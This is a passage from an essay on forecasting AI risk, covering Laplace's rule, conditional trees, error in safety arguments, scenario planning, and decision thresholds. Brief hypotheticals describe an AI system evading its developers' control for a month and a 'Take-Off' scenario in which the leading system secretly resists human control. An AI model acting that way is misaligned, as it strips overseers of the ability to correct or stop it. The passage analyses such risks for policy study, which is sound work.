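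Nuclear weapons provide a worked case. From 1946 to 1996, nobody used one in combat for 51 years. A forecaster in 1997 who treated each year as a trial would have put the chance for that year at 1/53, or 1.9%. To get the chance over several years, she multiplies the chances of getting through each one. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of getting through m more years is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

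For 25 years this is 52/77, so the chance of at least one use is 32%. A steady 1.9% a year would have given 38%, but under Laplace's rule every quiet year lowers the estimate for the next. The averages that Tetlock's forecasters gave in 1997 were all lower:

| Period from 1997 | Laplace's rule | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16% | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 32% | 11% | 18% |
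| 50 years | 49% | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 66% | 40% | 42% |

The forecasters knew facts the rule leaves out, such as the end of the Cold War. No attack occurred in the 25 years, but this favours the specialists' 11% over the rule's 32% by only 1.3 to 1.

The main objection to the rule is that its answer can depend heavily on when the count begins. Consider a US–China cap on training runs by the end of 2035, with data to the end of 2025. A forecaster who starts in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, has three years without a deal. The rule gives

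10 / (3 + 1 + 10) = 0.71.

A forecaster who starts counting in 1956, when researchers held the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, has 70 years without a deal and gets 10/81, or 12%. Neither start date is obviously right. There were no training runs to cap in 1956, and with the short record the answer depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption, which gives a treaty a 50% chance in the first year. Smaller choices matter less when the record is long. For nuclear weapons, counting months instead of years changes the 25-year figure only from 32% to 33%.

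Extinction risk is harder to judge from the historical record, because people can only observe a past in which humanity survived, however dangerous it was. A long history of survival is therefore less reassuring than 51 years without a nuclear attack, since people could have survived an attack and recorded it.

### Trees of early signs

Forecasters can also look for events in the near future that should change their minds about the distant outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to do this. A concerned group of experts put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers they expected to change their beliefs the most.

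Each such question can be the first fork of a conditional tree. The forecaster gives a probability for the sign and a probability of catastrophe on each branch, and the law of total probability checks the result. Suppose the sign is that an AI system evades its developers' control for a month before 2030. With invented figures that match the groups' totals, the tree might be:

| | Chance of the sign | Catastrophe if it appears | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Total |
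|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 40% | 32% | 12% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 10% | 0.66% | 0.06% | 0.12% |

If the sign appears, it favours the concerned group by 4 to 1, and its absence favours the sceptics by 1.5 to 1. Everyone also knows in advance how far they should revise their forecasts. A sceptic who has written down 0.66% can't easily declare afterwards that the escape was irrelevant. Tetlock and colleagues recommend commitments of this kind for the dispute over long-range forecasting, because without them each side can explain away nearly any result.

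But the groups in the example would still disagree about the probability of the catastrophe by a factor of almost 50 after the sign appeared. Most of their disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is once the sign has appeared, and by 2030 they would have tested only their forecasts of the sign.

The 2022 tournament suggests that this is common. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term developments than about the risks from AI. If both sides give a sign the same probability, its appearance can't show which of them forecasts better. It can bring them closer only if they agreed beforehand to respond to it differently. A search for signs may fail to find a good one, perhaps because the two sides disagree about how people would cope with AI far more capable than anything they will see by 2030.

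### Allowing for a faulty argument

A very low probability often comes from a calculation, and the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a risk at one in a billion has really given the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The law of total probability gives

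P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a calculation gives a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. Then

P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00001099,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of error. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total, while checking it for mistakes could lower it a great deal.

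A 1% chance of serious error in an argument is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The argument's theory, the model built on it, or the arithmetic may be wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American physicists expected a nuclear explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

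One of their examples is a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The argument took about 30 steps and put the chance that one kind of exotic matter would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. When the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it.

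Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier estimate. Correcting an error can therefore lower a risk estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when a calculated risk is already tiny, almost any other value would be higher, so the possibility of error raises the estimate on balance. They also recommend adding independent arguments, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider, because a disaster would then require several of them to fail.

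A more serious objection concerns the 1 in 1,000. The result depends almost entirely on that figure, and nobody has data on how often catastrophes follow from faulty safety arguments. At 1 in 100,000, the total in the example falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. At 1 in 10, it rises to about 1,000 in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest term to estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Any realistic allowance for error would be far larger than that. Allowing for error therefore shows that 10⁻⁴⁰ is too confident, but not what number should replace it.

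Critics also worry that the method would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for the pencil to end the world, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. In any case, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes.

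Allowing for error in the argument also changes larger figures less. If a calculation gives 5% and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the total must lie between 4.95% and 5.95%, whatever the risk would be if the argument failed. But few people would give an argument about the long-term behaviour of AI systems and governments only a 1% chance of being wrong. With a 50% chance, the total could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%, so the forecaster still has to judge the risk directly.

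The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, as in the worked example. It would be wrong to correct this to 11 in a million automatically, because a credence is supposed to include the forecaster's doubts about her own reasoning already, and the correction might count them twice. An organiser can check whether her figure includes them by asking for the probability her argument gives, the chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk of extinction if it is wrong. If she answers 1 in a million, 1% and 1 in 1,000, which together imply about 11 in a million, but had earlier stated a total of 1 in a million, her answers are incoherent and she has to revise at least one of them.

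## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities at all

Many scenario writers decline to give probabilities because forecasts of distant AI outcomes are hard to check. They want policymakers to prepare for several futures instead of just one. They still make many judgements about likelihood, some in words and some through their choice of scenarios.

### Scenario sets without numbers

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is meant to give British government departments a common baseline. The office chose six "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, how widely its development and use are spread, how secure it is, how far people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far nations cooperate. It combined different outcomes for these into five scenarios:

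- **Slow Burn.** AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected.
- **Open Frontier.** Progress slows, but many companies and countries compete at the frontier and malicious use is widespread.
- **Augmented Growth.** Progress continues, humans stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy.** Progress continues, two US companies dominate, and AI replaces many workers.
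- **Take-Off.** AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

The office puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes uncertainty from risk, and holds that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty. The design of the scenarios would also make probabilities awkward. The scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, since the real future could mix several or pass from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to sum to 100%. The scenarios also leave out any UK government intervention, so a probability would apply only if the government didn't intervene.

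The scenarios imply some likelihoods even without explicit probabilities. The office expects the frontier AI market to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, which implies that Open Frontier is less likely than not. Even the office's lowest capability score describes systems much better than today's, so a reader who expects AI to stall has no scenario to use. The office also tells policymakers to ask whether a proposal makes certain scenarios more likely, a question they can't answer without comparing likelihoods.

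The Department of Health and Social Care went further when it adapted the scenarios. It took high AI capability as given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, explaining that the question for health care was how the country would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. This reasoning amounts to giving Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which it dropped, a probability near zero. A department could reasonably drop even a likely scenario because it puts little strain on its policies, but that was not the reason given here.

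The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, each with two endings, which range from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. The Centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead there. Yet one of the report's main takeaways is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely."

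The Centre for Future Generations' method also required judgements of probability. The Centre began with nine yes-or-no parameters, which allow 2^9, or 512, combinations, and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an escalating US–China race in which AI research has not been automated. That decision removes a quarter of the combinations, although two governments might well start such a race in the hope of automating research. The Centre also left out a future in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered this future plausible but less relevant to policy, so readers can't infer how likely misuse is from how often it appears in the scenarios.

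Convergence Analysis argues for scenario planning on the grounds that neither AI experts nor forecasters predict AI developments reliably. On one set of yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus forecasters had a Brier score of 0.207, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Convergence Analysis still presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. A strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most work in only some, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

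Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use words throughout. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and eventually use it to halt frontier development. In the others, the US races to build superintelligence in a national project, governments regulate companies lightly, or rival states hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the danger in each:

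| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" covers lasting harmful conditions such as a stable global dictatorship. Anyone who accepts these ratings can rank the Off Switch first without numbers, because no other scenario is safer in any column. But the national project has less risk of misuse than light regulation and more risk of war and lock-in, so choosing between them depends on how large a risk "Low", "Mid" and "High" each represent.

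The ratings also leave out how likely each scenario is. Barnett and Scher consider light regulation likely in the short term but untenable in the long run, and say they are very unsure whether the threat of sabotage is a likely regime. They concede that an Off Switch would be difficult to implement, but a campaigner deciding whether to work for one needs to know how difficult, which she can't learn from the ratings.

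### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers debated whether scenarios should carry probabilities before AI governance researchers did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, generated with six computer models. The panel argued that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the 40, and that the full range best described the uncertainty.

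The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts refused to tell them, they would supply their own probabilities. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the worry that policymakers would do this without the established techniques experts use to control bias.

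*Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) replied two months later that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. The paper argued that emissions depend on human choices, such as how many children people have and which technologies companies develop, and that no repeated experiment can reveal objective probabilities for such choices.

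Users soon supplied the missing probabilities. The panel had projected that the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. In 2001, climate modellers treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% interval of 1.7°C to 4.9°C if governments adopted no climate policies. If the remaining 10% is divided equally between the two ends, warming above 4.9°C has a 5% chance. A reader who instead assumed that every temperature in the panel's range was equally likely would get

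(5.8 − 4.9) / (5.8 − 1.4) = 0.20,

or four times as much. Neither assumption came from the panel, and equal weights for scenarios raise the familiar problem of partition dependence.

Other researchers counted how often each level of emissions appeared across many models, or put subjective probabilities on the models' inputs. By 2002, some of the panel's own contributors were pushing for agreed probability distributions in its next assessment. The problem returned with a later generation of scenarios, when many studies described RCP8.5, the one with the highest emissions, as "business as usual". The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised that description as misleading in 2020.

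Schneider was therefore right about what users would do. Grubler and Nakicenovic were right that no one can measure an objective chance for human choices, but this isn't a reason to withhold a credence, because a credence isn't a measurement of that chance.

A better reason for caution is that readers may mistake a credence for a fact. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) warn that people tend to treat any published probability distribution as a true description of the future. They also expect policymakers to believe whichever experts give probabilities that suit their politics. Withholding probabilities doesn't solve the second problem, because policymakers can then invent their own, which are even easier to fit to their politics.

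### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against using scenario probabilities in AI policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability and reject all three for extinction caused by AI.

**Induction from past cases.** A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of millions of similar drivers. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and the available comparisons, such as earlier technologies or species that others have driven out, differ from AI in ways that could matter a great deal.

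This objection is strong against probabilities of extinction but weaker against many other parts of a scenario. There are past cases of arms treaties and government takeovers of private industries, and these at least limit what forecasters can reasonably say, even if they disagree about the right reference class.

Astronomers can deduce the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth, because they understand the physics and can measure its orbit. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave or how governments will respond to them. The probability at every step of Carlsmith's six-step chain comes from a person's judgement rather than from theory, so the best argument for the chain is still that it shows where people disagree.

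The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that such estimates differ enormously and that nobody can check forecasters' skill on these events, and the track record is indeed thin. They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason, even when expressed as a percentage.

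Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for one-off events. He argues that people who refuse to give a number still need to say how likely things are, and end up expressing the same judgement in vaguer words such as "unlikely", which could mean one in five or one in a million. Giving a number also doesn't imply having a lot of evidence. For example, 50% is the right chance of heads on the first toss of a fair coin or of a coin biased in an unknown direction.

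Alexander also points to people who forecast many different one-off events, such as elections and wars, and are well calibrated over the whole collection. Their calibration refutes the claim that a probability makes no sense unless the event can be repeated. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who can accept that a 3% chance of extinction is meaningful and still doubt that anyone can tell 3% from 0.03%. Election forecasters soon see the results and can learn from their mistakes, so their skill is weak evidence that anyone can make that distinction for extinction.

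A legislature shouldn't ban something merely because a panel's median estimate is 5%, but it can examine the panel's written reasons and use the number to see how much weight the panel gives them. Officials who withhold the number may still act on it privately, which would make their decision harder to challenge.

### The threshold in a decision

A government can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate the risk, because it must still adopt a policy or reject it. Suppose a policy costs C and would cut the chance of a disaster by a fraction f. Write L for the loss if the disaster happens and p for its chance without the policy. The expected benefit is p × f × L, which exceeds the cost if

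p > C / (f × L).

The right-hand side is a threshold. Someone who rejects the policy based only on these costs and benefits is acting as if the probability were below that threshold.

Take two invented policies. A programme of inspections costs $20 billion, and a long halt to frontier development costs $20 trillion in lost growth. Assume that either would halve the risk of extinction by 2100, and that the government values the lives of 340 million citizens at $10 million each, ignoring foreigners and future generations. The loss is then $3,400 trillion. For inspections, the threshold is

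0.02 / (0.5 × 3,400) = 0.000012,

or about one in 85,000. For the halt, it is a thousand times higher, at about 1.2%.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. Both are far above the threshold for inspections, so the government doesn't need to know which group is right to decide on inspections. The threshold for the halt lies between them, so the superforecasters' figure would count against a halt and the experts' figure in favour. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore matters most for expensive policies.

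The fraction f is at least as hard to estimate as the risk. If both policies would cut the risk by only a twentieth, the thresholds rise tenfold. Inspections are still justified on either group's estimate, but the halt is now justified only if the risk is at least 12%, which is higher than both estimates. Thresholds are useful because they show which uncertain numbers could change the decision.

A decision does not always reveal what a government believes. It may reject inspections because they would be illegal or because it doubts that it could run them. Even when cost is the only reason, rejecting them shows only that it puts the risk below one in 85,000. Critics worry that a large enough loss can make almost any remote danger seem worth preventing. When the threshold is as low as one in 85,000, a government should check that the argument for the danger rests on more than the size of the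 loss.

### Ranges and words

An expert who is uncomfortable with a single figure can give a range. If she puts the risk between 0.1% and 1%, the whole range is above the threshold for inspections and below the 1.2% threshold for the halt, so both decisions are clear. If she says 0.1% to 5%, the range includes 1.2%, and the government needs another rule to decide on the halt. She can always protect herself by widening the range, but a range of 0% to 100% would not help the government make either decision.

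Words can express a range too, if everyone uses them the same way. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Although they had all agreed to the wording, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

Some official scales assign percentages to words that express probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. British intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55% to 75%. The Government Office for Science writes that AI systems "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, but gives no scale, so a reader can't tell which meaning applies, if either. A definition in the text helps only if readers remember it, so printing the percentages beside the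 word each time is safer.

Even well-defined words are hard to combine. Suppose a panel says that automated AI research is likely, that a US–China race is likely if research is automated, and that an accident is likely if there is a race. If "likely" means at least 66%, the chance of all three could be as low as

0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.29.

A reader who remembers that every step was "likely" may well think the whole sequence is likely too, when it could be unlikely. Anyone who wants the probability of the whole sequence has to turn the words back into numbers.

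### Policies that do tolerably well everywhere

A planner who distrusts all these probabilities can look for a robust policy, one that does tolerably well in every scenario. The Government Office for Science recommends this approach when it tells departments to test a policy against all five of its scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

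The invented scenarios of a deal, a race and neither can show how this differs from maximising expected value. A government has a fixed budget for AI policy. It can spend it all on a national AI programme, spend it all on inspectors and monitoring equipment, or split it between the two. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars, and the expected values use the analyst's probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

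| Policy | Deal | Race | Neither | Expected value | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National programme | −40 | 60 | 10 | 25 | −40 |
| Inspections | 70 | −30 | 0 | −1 | −30 |
| Split | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 10 |

The national programme has the highest expected value, but if "tolerable" means never losing money, only the split is tolerable. Compared with the national programme, the split costs the government $9 billion on average and $40 billion if there is a race, but leaves it $55 billion better off if there is a deal. The $9 billion resembles an insurance premium, and a government that could easily absorb a loss of $40 billion has little reason to pay it.

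The table also shows how little the government needs to know. The national programme and the split do equally well under "neither", so the probability of that scenario doesn't affect the choice between them. The national programme has the higher expected value if

60 × P(race) − 40 × P(deal) > 20 × P(race) + 15 × P(deal),

which simplifies to P(race) > 1.375 × P(deal). The government therefore only has to judge whether a race is at least 1.4 times as likely as a deal. The analyst thinks it is 2.5 times as likely, so she could be wrong by quite a lot without changing the answer.

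Lempert and colleagues recommend much the same order of work for climate policy. Analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions and look for a strategy that performs well in most runs. They then examine the runs in which it performs badly and work out how probable those conditions would have to be to justify abandoning it. In one such study, how fast to cut emissions in the near term depended mainly on the chance of drastic climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate, so policymakers could largely ignore the other uncertainties.

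A weakness of robust choice is that its answer depends on the list of scenarios. Suppose the split's $10 billion under "neither" is an average over many futures, including a war over Taiwan in which the split would lose $50 billion. If the planner lists the war separately, every expected value stays the same, but the split no longer passes the test. She could keep dividing scenarios until no policy passed. To stop before then, she has to decide that some futures are too unlikely to plan for, which is a judgement of probability. The Centre for Future Generations made the same kind of judgement when it discarded implausible combinations.

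Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts' judgements determine which models, futures and strategies a study includes, and say critics should ask which plausible ones are missing. They also think the usual method, estimating probabilities first and then choosing the best policy, is probably more useful when there is little opportunity to hedge. Some choices about AI are hard to hedge. A government can't both halt frontier development and race at full speed, although it can fund inspectors and a national programme at the same time.

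A state could prepare for a halt in AI development without starting one, by building what Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want it, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. That makes it a candidate for a robust policy. But they admit that a government might abuse it for authoritarian ends, though they think careful design and multilateral enforcement could make this less likely. A state that expects to need the switch will accept more of that risk than one that doesn't. Two states could therefore agree on what would happen in each scenario and still disagree about whether to build the switch, because they assign the scenarios different probabilities.
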